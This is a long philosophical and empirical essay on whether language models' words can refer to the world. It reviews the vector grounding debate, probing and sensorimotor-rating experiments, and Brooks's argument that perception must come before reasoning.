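The question needs restating for language models, because they turn each piece of text into a vector, or list of numbers, and do arithmetic with the vectors rather than working with arbitrary tokens like HORSE. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so "horse" ends up closer to "donkey" than to "Tuesday". But closeness is a relation between words, and it isn't obvious how it could connect any of them to a horse. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière named this difficulty in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023).

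### The argument from form

The case against the models goes like this:

1. A model that learns from text receives only the form of language, meaning the marks themselves and the patterns they make.
2. Form does not fix what words are about.
3. A system's words refer to something only if the system itself has some connection to it.
4. So the model's words refer to nothing, except through the people who interpret them.

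The form of a text might not be enough to determine what its words refer to. If a planet were the exact mirror image of the earth, people there would write the same books, letter for letter, but their "left" would mean what people on earth call right. A model trained on their books would be identical to one trained on ours, so nothing in the text determines which side "left" refers to. But the two sets of books have different causes, and where a text comes from might determine what its words refer to when its form doesn't.

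Bender and Koller (2020) gave the best-known version of the argument in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers, alone on separate islands, talk by telegraph over an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, then cuts the cable and answers one of them in the other's place. Bender and Koller predicted that the islander would find the octopus out when a bear attacked and she asked how to defend herself with some sticks. The octopus can give no useful advice because it has never connected the word "stick" with a stick.

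As a prediction about language models, this turned out to be wrong, since they give plausible answers to questions of this kind. Gubelmann (2024), in *Pragmatic Norms Are All You Need*, adds that the test was a poor one because most people couldn't give useful advice about fighting bears either, and nobody concludes that they don't understand the word "stick". Gubelmann also extends the story with two more islanders, who are expert bear fighters and talk about nothing else. After listening to them for long enough, the octopus could give excellent advice without ever having come across a bear, so it originally failed because it hadn't heard the right conversations.

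Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore retell the story with an octopus so good that the islanders may never notice the change. This octopus no longer fails at anything, so the story now depends entirely on the feeling, which many people will still have, that its signals mean nothing to it.

### Function and history

Part of the confusion comes from the word "grounding", which researchers use for at least five things. Coelho Mollo and Millière separate them by what they connect a word such as "dog" to:

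| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | The system's own representations of how dogs look, sound and feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Stored information about dogs, for example in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding answers the question, because the other kinds either connect one representation to another or take meaning for granted. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees with this choice but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

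Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same point against Harnad's 1990 proposal. An internal image of a horse is another representation, so we still need to explain what makes it about horses. Harnad replied in *Vector Grounding* (2023) that they had misunderstood him. For him, "apple" is grounded if the system can recognise and handle apples, which is an ability rather than a link to an inner picture. That is a fair answer, although his 1990 paper did make inner copies and filters central.

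Their own account borrows from theories that philosophers developed for brains. These theories start from causes: a state inside an animal is about dogs partly because dogs bring it about. But causes alone are not enough. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* points out, a blow to the head might bring about the same state, and the state isn't about blows to the head. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore require two things:

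1. The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
2. The state exists in its present form because carrying that information was useful. Evolution, learning or training selected it for this.

The second condition relies on a standard account of biological function. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, since animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood. Similarly, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, and such a neuron fails at its function when it fires without an edge present. Function therefore lets the theory account for error, which causal links alone can't do.

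The first condition is the easier one for a language model to meet. People write about the world after seeing it, measuring it and arguing about it, so the patterns in their writing carry information about it. The model's link to the world is indirect, but so are many human links. Most people have never been near enriched uranium but can still talk about it, because their knowledge comes through books and teachers from people who have.

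Predicting the next word doesn't obviously meet the second condition, since success depends only on what comes next in the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière look mainly at whether the training that follows meets it. In one common method, people rank several answers to the same question, using criteria that usually include factual accuracy. Developers train a second network to predict the rankings, then adjust the language model to produce answers that the second network scores higher.

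Suppose many people write that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Training a model only to predict text rewards it for repeating the mistake where people tend to make it. If raters check their facts, later training rewards "Canberra" instead, and the internal states that produce this answer survive because Canberra is the capital. To refer to the world, the model only needs states that training selected for getting such facts right, even if it sometimes gets them wrong.

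The weak point is that the reward depends on what the raters believe about Australia. If they all believed that Sydney was the capital, the same training would reward "Sydney". So perhaps the states have the function of matching what raters believe, and track the facts only as far as the raters know them. This worry is smaller when the reward comes from running a program or checking a sum, because the result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

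More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that predicting text can sometimes be enough by itself for a model to refer to the world. If 1,000 facts can each be phrased in 50 ways, a network that memorises sentences has to store 50,000 of them, while one that learns facts and phrasings separately has only 1,050 things to learn. Training therefore favours states that track the facts behind the sentences. Their best example is a network that learned to predict moves from records of Othello games and turned out to keep track of the board. They expect this only in limited domains, since ordinary writing lacks the fixed rules of a game.

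Reference doesn't imply understanding. A neuron that detects edges doesn't understand edges, and Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that language models understand anything. In a 2026 blog post, also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they add that a model's states might be about things that don't match human concepts. A state that is active when the model writes "uranium" could then refer to something in the world other than uranium. One reader commented that engineers also adjust the internal states of a simple industrial controller until those states guide it successfully, and asked how language models differ. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the controller represents temperature in a very basic way. Reference would then require fairly little, but even this basic kind would be enough to defeat an argument that language models have none.

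### Do words need a link to things?

Gubelmann rejects the premise that a system's words need a connection to things. In Gubelmann's view, Harnad's problem arises from a particular theory of mind, associated mainly with Fodor, which holds that people think in an unconscious inner language sometimes called Mentalese. Nobody speaks Mentalese or corrects anyone else's use of it, so it is puzzling how its symbols could come to mean anything.

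On the pragmatist theory that Gubelmann adopts from Wittgenstein and the American philosopher Robert Brandom, words get their meaning from the rules a community of speakers follows in using them. "This is a dog" can make a claim because English speakers have rules about when it is correct to say it, whereas they have no such rules for "tkr br drkg". A language model can learn the patterns these rules produce in what people write, and on this view no further link between each word and its object is necessary.

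Gubelmann argues that the vectors inside the model would need grounding only if they were symbols in something like Mentalese, and that nobody has given a good reason to think they are. Fodor inferred that people have such an inner language because they can produce endlessly many new sentences and because their thoughts are systematically related, as when they draw valid deductions. Gubelmann wrote in 2024 that there was no solid evidence of either ability in language models. Models have since become far better at deduction, which removes much of the reason for denying that they have an inner language, though it doesn't prove that they do.

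The theory also addresses a different question from Harnad's, which was what words mean to the system itself. It explains why "dog" in a model's output means dog in English, but the word would mean the same on a sign, which understands nothing. In slides for a 2024 workshop, Gubelmann concedes that on the pragmatist view a model does not understand meaning, even though there may be no limit in principle to how well it can use language. The theory is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a chatbot's sentences are useful to its readers, but it seems to imply that the words mean nothing to the chatbot.

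### Circumventing the problem

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept the conclusion of the argument from form. They hold that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by working on text that people have already given meaning.

They compare two ways of getting an answer. A person can consult reliable texts and work out what follows. Or the person can type a prompt into a trained model and interpret what comes out. Let h be the person's situation, including what they know and what they want to find out. Then P_human(h) is the set of statements that an idealised person could draw from reliable texts, and P_AI(h) is the set that the user draws from the model's output. The output is sound if

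P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

which means that every statement in the model's set is also in the human one. If reliable texts list light, water and carbon dioxide as what photosynthesis needs, and the model answers "light, carbon dioxide and soil", the soil makes the answer unsound.

Floridi and colleagues call any such failure a hallucination, even if the extra statement is true. Their example is a support chatbot at the payments company Klarna that correctly answered a programming question, although nothing in the company's support documents backed up the answer. This definition suits an assistant that should stick to its sources, but it is less suited to discovery, because a new and true result would also count as a hallucination unless the idealised person could have worked it out from existing texts.

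Their diagram has an arrow for experience that runs directly from people to the world, but the model's route to the world does not include it. On this view, a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", and a human reader connects the sentence to the city. The diagram illustrates the view clearly but doesn't prove it. Coelho Mollo and Millière would add another arrow, from the world through authors and their texts to the model.

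Floridi and colleagues reply that such a link is parasitic on other people's grounding, and that "inheritance is not possession". They answer Gubelmann similarly, arguing that a speaker who makes a claim is responsible for it and may have to defend it, while a model only adjusts its weights when it gets a low reward. So people use language models within their practices, but the models don't take part in them.

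The two sides also explain a model's mistakes differently. If a model puts the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, Floridi and colleagues attribute the error to its lack of access to Paris, without which it can't check its words. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the same answer can be a misrepresentation, and only a state with the function of getting things right can misrepresent anything. Mistakes alone can't settle the dispute, since people with plenty of experience of the world also make false statements about it.

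### Harnad's answer

Harnad responded in December 2025 that the models are cheating, not circumventing the symbol grounding problem. The Turing test was meant to show that someone had worked out how to build a system with human verbal abilities. A language model passes it by using an enormous collection of crib notes, the writings of people who do know what their words refer to. He thinks Turing would have ruled this out if he had thought of it.

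Harnad and Floridi's group agree that the models have no grounding, and disagree mostly about what they want from them. Going round the problem is fine if the aim is a useful way to get at human knowledge, but Harnad wants to explain how minds work, and a machine that borrows its answers from minds leaves that unexplained. "Crib notes" is a somewhat misleading name for what a model has, because a model can often combine what it has learned to answer a new question, whereas a student with crib notes gets stuck when a question isn't covered. Harnad grants that models recombine what people have written, and thinks this is how they simulate understanding.

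His better argument, about the comparison with uranium, is that people can learn words from other words only because they learned some directly. In *Vector Grounding*, he discusses people blind from birth who know a great deal about colour. They understand what sighted people tell them because enough of the words connect to things they have touched, heard and done. A language model has learned no words directly, so on his account it can't learn any indirectly either. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that a model's complete dependence on others is a substantial difference from the biological case.

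The mirror-image planet helps show the limits of this argument. If reference depends on where information comes from, a model's word "left" could refer to left rather than right even if all its information were second-hand. If a word must connect to something the system can do, a model that has never turned left is missing something, however good its sources. Harnad is right that the model lacks such an ability, but he hasn't shown that information must pass through the system's own senses and movements before a word can refer.

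It follows from Harnad's view that people can learn from a source that doesn't understand what it teaches, as they do from a dictionary. He accepts that they can likewise extend their vocabulary by reading what a language model writes, even though he thinks its words mean nothing to it.

### Images and tools

The four positions apply roughly as follows to models that learn only from text and to models that also take images or use tools:

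| Position | Learns from text only | Also sees images | Acts through tools and gets feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | Can refer if training rewards true answers | Images alone make no difference | Can refer if training selects states that lead to success |
| Gubelmann | The problem does not arise | The same | The same |
| Floridi and colleagues | Only borrows meaning | Borrows from more kinds of content | Tool results are more content |
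| Harnad | Cannot refer | Seeing without acting is not enough | Needs a robot's ability to deal with things |

Images pose a problem for two of these. In an early version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière concluded that CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions, does not refer to anything, because nothing in its training rewarded getting the world right. This is hard to reconcile with what they say about Othello. If predicting moves can select for states that track the board, then matching pictures with captions can presumably select for states that track balls and dogs, since these are what the pictures and captions have in common.

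Floridi and colleagues argue that a digital photograph is itself a representation, so a model that connects the word "cup" with pixels has only connected two representations. But a cup causes the pattern in a camera's sensor much as it causes the pattern on a retina, and no one has to describe the cup first. They answer that people have a rich, continuous experience of cups and that a model only processes data. That may well be true, but it means the model needs something like human experience as well as a causal link to the world. Whether it has such experience is closer to a question about consciousness than about reference.

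The same difficulty arises with tools. Floridi and colleagues treat whatever a tool returns as more content for the model to process, and hold that repeating ungrounded steps never produces grounding. This is plausible for a search engine, which returns what people have written, but less so for a thermometer that a model can read over a network. No person wrote the reading down, so the model isn't getting it from someone who already knew the temperature.

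Coelho Mollo and Millière think it matters how the feedback is used. In SayCan, a 2022 project, a language model broke requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps that a robot carried out. The model was not trained on whether the robot succeeded, so they think the robot's body contributed nothing to what the model's words referred to. They contrast this with an agent in a simulated room that learned made-up names like "dax" and got a reward for picking up the right object. In their 2026 post, they add that newer robot models also train on perception and action together. They are less certain about a system that combines a language model with a memory, a planner and tools, because it's unclear which part would refer.

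Software tools are an awkward case for Harnad, who requires a link between words and the physical world. A model that finds a file, opens it and deletes it can apparently recognise and handle files, much as Etzioni's Unix program could, so requiring a physical link for the word "file" seems arbitrary. Harnad's work on grounding sets, the starting words from which a learner can learn all the others by looking them up, provides a stronger reply. A learner who started with only words like "file", "folder" and "error" would be very unlikely to learn "pear" or "misfortune" this way. So such a model might have a few grounded words and still be far from having a grounded language.

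### What would count against each position

Experiments could test Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim about a particular model. If researchers altered the states that supposedly carry a fact and the model's answers about it stayed the same, those states would not be carrying it. Researchers could also train a model with raters who shared a few false beliefs, then check whether its answers to new questions matched the facts or the raters' beliefs. If the answers always matched the raters' beliefs, that would suggest that training had selected for approval. Neither result would refute Coelho Mollo and Millière's general theory of reference, which has to be judged by how well it explains representation in animals as well as machines.

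According to Gubelmann, the evidence that would matter is decisive reasons to think that language models work with something like Mentalese. If models kept failing at a language task however much relevant text they had, that would also count against the prediction that their performance has no limit in principle.

Floridi and colleagues' only prediction that could prove false is that no technical method can eliminate hallucinations from language models. But if models became as reliable as careful experts, Floridi and colleagues could still say that the models had only become better at borrowing grounding. They leave open whether a machine with much richer senses and movements could ever have grounding of its own, and they don't describe a test that would settle the question.

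Harnad does describe a test. A language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it" if it could learn to recognise and handle things on something like a human scale, but no future version of ChatGPT could persuade him while limited to words. How the robot learned would matter too, because Harnad holds that grounding comes only from trial and error with the things themselves. Suppose someone gave a camera and an arm to a model that had only ever read about pears, and it could pick the ripe ones out of a bowl almost at once. Harnad could say that its word "pear" became grounded at that moment and not before, but there would have been hardly any trial and error to ground it.

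## Experiments on what language models know about the physical world

Researchers can measure how much a language model has learned about pears, cities and colours, whether or not its word "pear" refers to pears. They examine the numbers inside the model, or ask it questions and compare its answers with people's. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* argues that if a text-only model's representations don't measurably differ from those of a learner with senses, there is little reason to think that grounding matters for the task being tested. If they do differ, it argues, the two learners can't be equally good models of the human mind, and new data from people should decide between them.

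### Reading a map out of a model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a new list of numbers. *Probing* tests whether a simple function can read a particular property, such as a city's latitude, from this internal activity:

1. Researchers run the model on thousands of place names and record the list of numbers, h, that one layer produces for each.
2. For most of the places, they find weights w and a constant b that bring w·h + b as close as possible to the true latitude. This function is the probe.
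3. They use the probe to predict the latitudes of the remaining places.

The usual score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. Suppose four cities lie at 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees north, and the probe predicts 12, 19, 33 and 38. Its squared errors add up to 18. Guessing the average of 25 would give 500, so R² is 1 − 18/500, or about 0.96.

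Max Louwerse and Rolf Zwaan showed in 2009 that one can roughly estimate the positions of large American cities from how newspapers use their names. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama 2, a family of models trained on text, the names of nearly 40,000 places around the world and trained probes to predict each place's location from the models' internal activations. For the largest model, the predictions had an R² of about 0.91 on places not used to train the probe. More complicated probes did hardly any better, so the locations were easy to extract.

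But a probe can score well without finding a map. If it has learned where France is, and the model's activity shows that Lyon is French, it can put Lyon in roughly the right place. To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left whole countries out of the probe's training data. The predictions got worse but were still better than chance, and they tended to get the places' relative positions right even when the absolute positions were wrong. So only part of the 0.91 came from the probe learning where each country is.

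Another worry is that a probe with thousands of weights can fit almost anything. A standard control is to shuffle the labels, so that Lyon gets Lima's latitude, and check that the probe then fails on new places. Even a probe that passes this test shows only that the information is present. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the model's internal activity and see whether the output changes to match. When they altered the record of a square inside the network that learned to predict Othello moves, it predicted moves that were legal on the altered board.

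The probe also gets its orientation from the researchers' labelled examples. It would work just as well if they trained it on the coordinates of the mirror-image planet whose books match ours. The text supplies the arrangement of the places, but not which way round it goes.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick ran a similar test with directions in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022). They gave models small grids made of typed characters, with a few examples of what "left" meant in them, and tested related words such as "right". The smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 could often extend the scheme to words it had been given no examples of. It could also do this when the researchers rotated all the directions together, which preserves the relations between them, but it did worse when they assigned the directions at random. So the model had learned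 from text how the direction words relate to each other, and needed only a few examples to connect them to a grid.

### Colour without sight

Colour is a harder case than geography, because people rarely write down how similar two colours look. Mostafa Abdou and colleagues (2021) compared the distances between colour words inside several text-trained models with the distances between the colours in a system designed so that distance matches visible difference. The two sets matched significantly better than chance, though far from perfectly, and better for warm colours than for cool ones. Text evidently contains some information about which colours look alike.

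People born blind also learn about colour without seeing it. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues (2021) found that blind people are less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red, but that they reason about colour in much the same way. Both groups expect two bananas, or two stop signs, to be more alike in colour than two cars, and they give similar explanations. They also make similar predictions about invented objects.

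In an earlier study by Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), twenty people blind from birth sorted or ordered animals by size, shape, texture and colour. They agreed fairly well with sighted people on everything except colour. Sighted people found colour the easiest feature to put into words, so this result counts against the idea that blind people learn how things look by remembering descriptions. The blind participants' mistakes suggested that they were inferring an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived.

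Brain scans are consistent with this. Sighted people's knowledge of the colours of objects shows up both in areas that process colour and in a region near the front of the temporal lobe that also handles abstract meaning. In people blind from birth, it shows up only in the temporal region. Their knowledge of colour can't be a replay of seeing it, which counts against a strong version of Barsalou's theory.

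Even a modest language model will reliably complete "bananas are" with "yellow", which blind people do less reliably. The model has read far more text than they have. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. But as Harnad points out, blind people have learned many other words through touch, hearing and movement. They show that someone can understand colour without seeing it, but not that a learner with no senses could.

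### Asking models how people experience things

Xu and colleagues compared models with people on a much wider range of features. Psychologists had already collected ratings of thousands of English words from more than 4,000 people. The ratings covered general qualities, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a thing is, and how much people experience it through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, or through movements of five parts of the body. The team gave four models nearly the same instructions as the people for about 4,400 words. The team had to ask how much "human beings" experience each thing, because the models kept replying that they had no body.

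The study measured agreement by ranking the words by rating and comparing each model's order with people's. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation. On pleasantness, GPT-3.5 scored 0.90 and GPT-4 scored 0.93. GPT-4 scored only 0.66 on movements of the hand and arm. An early version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4 on movements of the foot and leg.

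People disagree with each other too, so the team also compared single runs of a model with single people. This table counts the features on which they found no good evidence that a model agreed with a person less than another person did:

| Model | Trained on images | General (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
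| Gemini 1.0 | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues suggest that the results were worst for movement either because people seldom describe their movements in writing or because movement depends more on experience.

They also argue that training on images helped. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most for features that correlate with vision in people's ratings, such as how easy something is to imagine. The strength of this correlation accounted for 70 per cent of the variation across features in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26 per cent in Gemini's improvement over PaLM.

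This is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways that OpenAI has not published. Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4. They take this as further support for their conclusion, but DeepSeek trained that model on text, so its performance suggests that images were not necessary for the improvement. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, call for similar tests with other senses, such as hearing. They also ask how far language and sensory experience can be separated if language already carries a lot of sensory information.

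### Ratings from newer models

Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, ran a comparable test on 21 models, including several leading ones from early 2026. The models rated 751 nouns on 14 features, five of them sensory: colour, visual form, sound, touch, and taste or smell. The only feature for movement was "self-motion". These are the correlations with people's ratings for some of the models:

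| Model | Takes images | Senses | Self-motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | Yes | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Qwen 3 8B | No | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Yes | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| Qwen 3-VL 8B | Yes | 0.30 | 0.56 |

The sensory gap has largely closed for the leading models. The most informative comparison is between the two Qwen models, because they are from the same family and about the same size. The text-only model agreed with people about the senses much more closely than the one that also takes images. Images may still help other models, but a model can evidently do well on this test without them.

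Gemini 3.1 Pro scored much lower on self-motion than Gemma 3 12B, a far smaller model from the same company. This is probably because the models interpret "I relate this word to self-motion" differently, not because Gemini knows so much less about movement. The test has only one question about movement, so it can't show whether the gap that Xu and colleagues found still exists.

*How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that a model with low scores may still contain the relevant knowledge. The study used fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrow task. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini's ratings of how far people experience things by sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's own ratings, although the model had been trained on images. After fine-tuning on people's ratings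 of 2,358 English words, its correlations were above 0.8 for 7 of the 11 senses and types of movement, on words outside the training set.

Ratings of one set of words can't have taught the model what the things named by other words look and feel like. It must already have had most of that information, and the training taught it how people use the scale. A version trained only on Dutch sensory ratings even got better at rating English words for movement. But training on similar information as questions and answers hardly improved the ratings, so the benefit was specific to the task. Matching people's ratings is also not the same as having the experience behind them.

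Chlapanis and colleagues found a much larger difference between models and people when they let the models answer freely. For each of 293 abstract nouns, models and people listed four properties or situations that came to mind. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people. The team sorted the answers into four types and compared how often each type occurred for each word. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people, and larger models did no better.

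The comparison with 0.97 is a little unfair. That figure compares the averages of two groups of people, whereas ten runs of a single model are more like one person answering ten times, and one person would also fall well short of 0.97. But the models' answers resembled each other more than they resembled people's, which individual quirks wouldn't explain. So models may contain rough information about how people experience things that appears in their answers only when someone asks for it.

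### A box in the room and the word "box"

None of these studies shows how a model comes to connect a word with something in its surroundings. In *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, first posted in 2025, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) watched this happen in small models that they trained from scratch. They used transcripts of adults talking with children, which include notes on what was going on, such as a child taking a book. Each word had one code number when it appeared in a note and another when someone said it, so the model had to learn any connection between "book" in a note and "book" in speech.

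The test used 100 common nouns. The model read a note saying that a child asked for a new book, followed by the child's words "I love this", and the researchers recorded the probability it gave to the spoken word "book". They then replaced the book in the note with a toy or another object. The measure of grounding was the average of

log [P(spoken "book" | book in the note) / P(spoken "book" | another object in the note)]

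For example, if the probability is 2 per cent with the book and 0.5 per cent with the toy, the ratio is 4 and its natural logarithm is about 1.4. A logarithm of zero would mean that the note made no difference.

The measure rose steadily as transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained. Early in training, the differences between nouns depended heavily on how often a noun's two forms had appeared near each other. Later they depended less on this, while the measure kept rising. The models had learned something more general than which pairs were frequent, although they had still learned it from the pairs in the transcripts.

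The connection was strongest in layers 7 to 9 of a 12-layer model. A transformer contains *attention heads*, components that carry information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. Wu and colleagues found a few heads in these layers that carried information from the object in the note to the position just before the spoken word. When they switched these heads off, the probability of the correct word fell by roughly half. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers had almost no effect. Unlike probing alone, this intervention shows that the model used the connection.

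The researchers also trained an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network that processes one word at a time and keeps a running summary of the text so far. The note made little difference to its predictions. Wu and colleagues say the LSTM failed because it has only its summary, which may have lost the word "book", while a transformer can look back at the word's exact position. That can't be the whole reason, because a newer recurrent design called Mamba-2 also keeps a summary of fixed size, and it succeeded. Mamba-2's summary is organised so that the network can retrieve particular items from it, which seems to matter more than keeping the original words.

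One objection is that the surroundings in this experiment were text. Somebody watched a child pick up a book and typed "book", so a person had already recognised the object for the model. The model learned to link one arbitrary code to another, much as someone might learn which words in two unknown languages go together. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can be seen as a study of how symbols get connected to each other. On Harnad's view, connecting symbols only to other symbols does not solve the grounding problem.

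Even the loose definition of grounding that Ma and Narayanan use, which allows for digital surroundings, doesn't clearly cover this case. Text can be part of the world that words are about, as when a program opens a file and the word "file" refers to that file. Here, though, the text was only a note about a book, and the model could not do anything to the note and see what happened.

To address part of this objection, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them. A separate network, trained only on images, converted each photograph into lists of numbers. For the mismatched case, an image generator painted over the object. The picture still helped the model predict the object's name, though less than the notes had, and attention heads in the middle layers again accounted for much of this effect. Nobody had labelled the objects for the image network,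 and light from an actual book had caused the pattern in the camera. This is much closer to Harnad's idea of attaching names to what the senses deliver. However, like the network trained on a boy's head-camera video, the model did not act on the objects it saw.

### Matching words to pictures without labels

Wu and colleagues trained their models on words and objects together. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) review evidence that even networks trained separately on text and on pictures arrange their representations in similar ways. If this is right, one can match words to pictures just by comparing the two arrangements.

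Suppose a text network gives similarities of 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.2 for dog and truck, and 0.1 for cat and truck. A picture network gives 0.7 for pictures A and B, 0.3 for B and C, and 0.2 for A and C. C is the odd one out, so it should be the truck. B is slightly more similar to C than A is, so B should be the dog. This difference is small, so a little noise would swap the cat and the dog. With more items, each has more similarities to match, which generally makes the right answer easier to find.

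One of the studies they review, by Schnaus and colleagues, tried every possible pairing of words with the ten categories in a small set of images, and at best matched all ten correctly. A method that could handle larger sets got 51 per cent right on a standard test with ten categories, where guessing would give 10 per cent. Another study, by Aho and colleagues, started from some words already linked to images and then matched two new words with two new images. It was right about 80 per cent of the time with 21 known links and about 90 per cent with 83.

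Similar methods can translate words between English and Spanish without a dictionary. This is relevant to Harnad's claim that a library of Chinese books would help a learner no more than a Chinese dictionary would. A library would help someone who already knows another language a good deal, because they could match its patterns to those of the language they know.

Ramidi and Scharp attribute the shared arrangement to human experience. Mountains and trails, for example, occur together in people's experience, so they also occur together in what people write and photograph. Ramidi and Scharp reject the more ambitious idea, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues called the Platonic representation hypothesis in 2024, that networks are converging on the underlying structure of reality. Their objection is that words and pictures of dragons also line up, even though dragons don't exist.

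The hypothesis of a single shared structure may still be too strong. Ramidi and Scharp acknowledge that the methods for turning data into vectors could make the arrangements look alike. Some of the agreement is also very weak. In one study that they count as support for the hypothesis, the similarities between words in two text models correlated at only 0.06 and 0.09 with the similarities in listeners' brain activity. Ten categories of everyday objects also cover only a small part of a language.

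Ramidi and Scharp also apply the hypothesis to Bender and Koller's octopus. If the octopus got a camera, it could try different ways of matching the arrangement of its pictures to that of the islanders' words. Once it had found a good match, it could work out roughly what a coconut looks like without having seen one. It would still need the camera, but much less than if it had never listened to the cable.

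## Must perception and movement come before reasoning?

Ramidi and Scharp's octopus gets its camera only after it has learned the patterns in the islanders' messages. Brooks thought engineers had to build intelligent machines in the opposite order, starting with perception and movement and adding reasoning later. His evidence included his robots and the history of life.

### The argument from evolution

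In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks dates the first single-celled life to about 3.5 billion years ago, fish and other vertebrates to 550 million, insects to 450 million, and humans in roughly their present form to 2.5 million. Agriculture came 19,000 years ago, writing less than 5,000 years ago, and expert knowledge in the last few hundred years. If those 3.5 billion years were a single year, insects would appear in mid-November, humans at about 5:45 p.m. on December 31, and writing within the last 45 seconds before midnight.

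Brooks infers that evolution spent its time on the hard part, which was getting animals to sense their surroundings and move well enough to survive and reproduce. He concludes that problem solving, language, expertise and reason must be "rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available".

But the time something took to evolve is a poor measure of how hard it is to build. For most of the three billion years before insects there were no animals, so animal senses and movement can't have been evolving then. By Brooks's dates, only 100 million years separate the first fish from the first insects, while nearly 450 million separate the first insects from people. Writing and expertise also spread through teaching, so they could develop quickly without genetic change.

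Hans Moravec, who had worked on the Stanford Cart, had better evidence, because he compared machines with people directly. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he observed that computers could match adults at draughts and intelligence tests but couldn't see and move about as well as a one-year-old. People now call this Moravec's paradox. His explanation was also evolutionary. People find seeing and walking easy because they have inherited very good machinery for both, and find mathematics hard because they have inherited very little for it. So the effort a person needs for a task is a bad guide to how hard the task is to program.

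Brooks also considered another explanation for the dates. Perhaps progress sped up because symbols had evolved, in which case symbols were the key invention and AI researchers could skip the slow early stages. Kirsh held a similar view, that concepts vastly multiply what a creature can do. Brooks replied that mobile robots built around symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones, because symbols without careful grounding don't match a robot's sensors and motors. This is a reasonable answer about robots, but it assumes that a machine that reasons with symbols has to be a robot.

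### Difficulty and dependence

The argument contains two claims that need separate tests. The *difficulty claim* is that sensing and moving are harder to build than reasoning. The *dependence claim* is that nobody can build reasoning without first building sensing and moving.

Brooks held both that perception and movement are harder than reasoning and that reasoning depends on them. He wrote in 1990 that a physically grounded system must extract all its knowledge from physical sensors, and he cited Moravec for the view that mobility, sharp vision and the ability to survive in changing surroundings are a necessary basis for true intelligence. But Moravec's paradox is hard to reconcile with the dependence claim, because a computer that plays good draughts but can't cross a room does some reasoning without those abilities. In 1990 one could answer that draughts is a narrow game and that general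 reasoning would be different.

### Mathematics without a body

That answer no longer works, because language models now prove theorems that mathematicians had long tried to prove. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in 2026, reports that the model scored 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of research-level problems. This is about as high as the test can measure. The model had also helped to solve long-standing open problems. OpenAI did not have to build a machine that could walk or pick things up first.

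Astra takes images as well as text, so it has some perception. But processing stored images is very different from moving around in a changing environment, which Brooks and Moravec thought was necessary.

A defender might also say that mathematics is an unusually favourable case, since it consists of symbols and exact rules. ARC-AGI-3 helps to check this with turn-based environments in which the player has to explore, work out the goal and discover how things behave. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of the levels. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a setup that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next.

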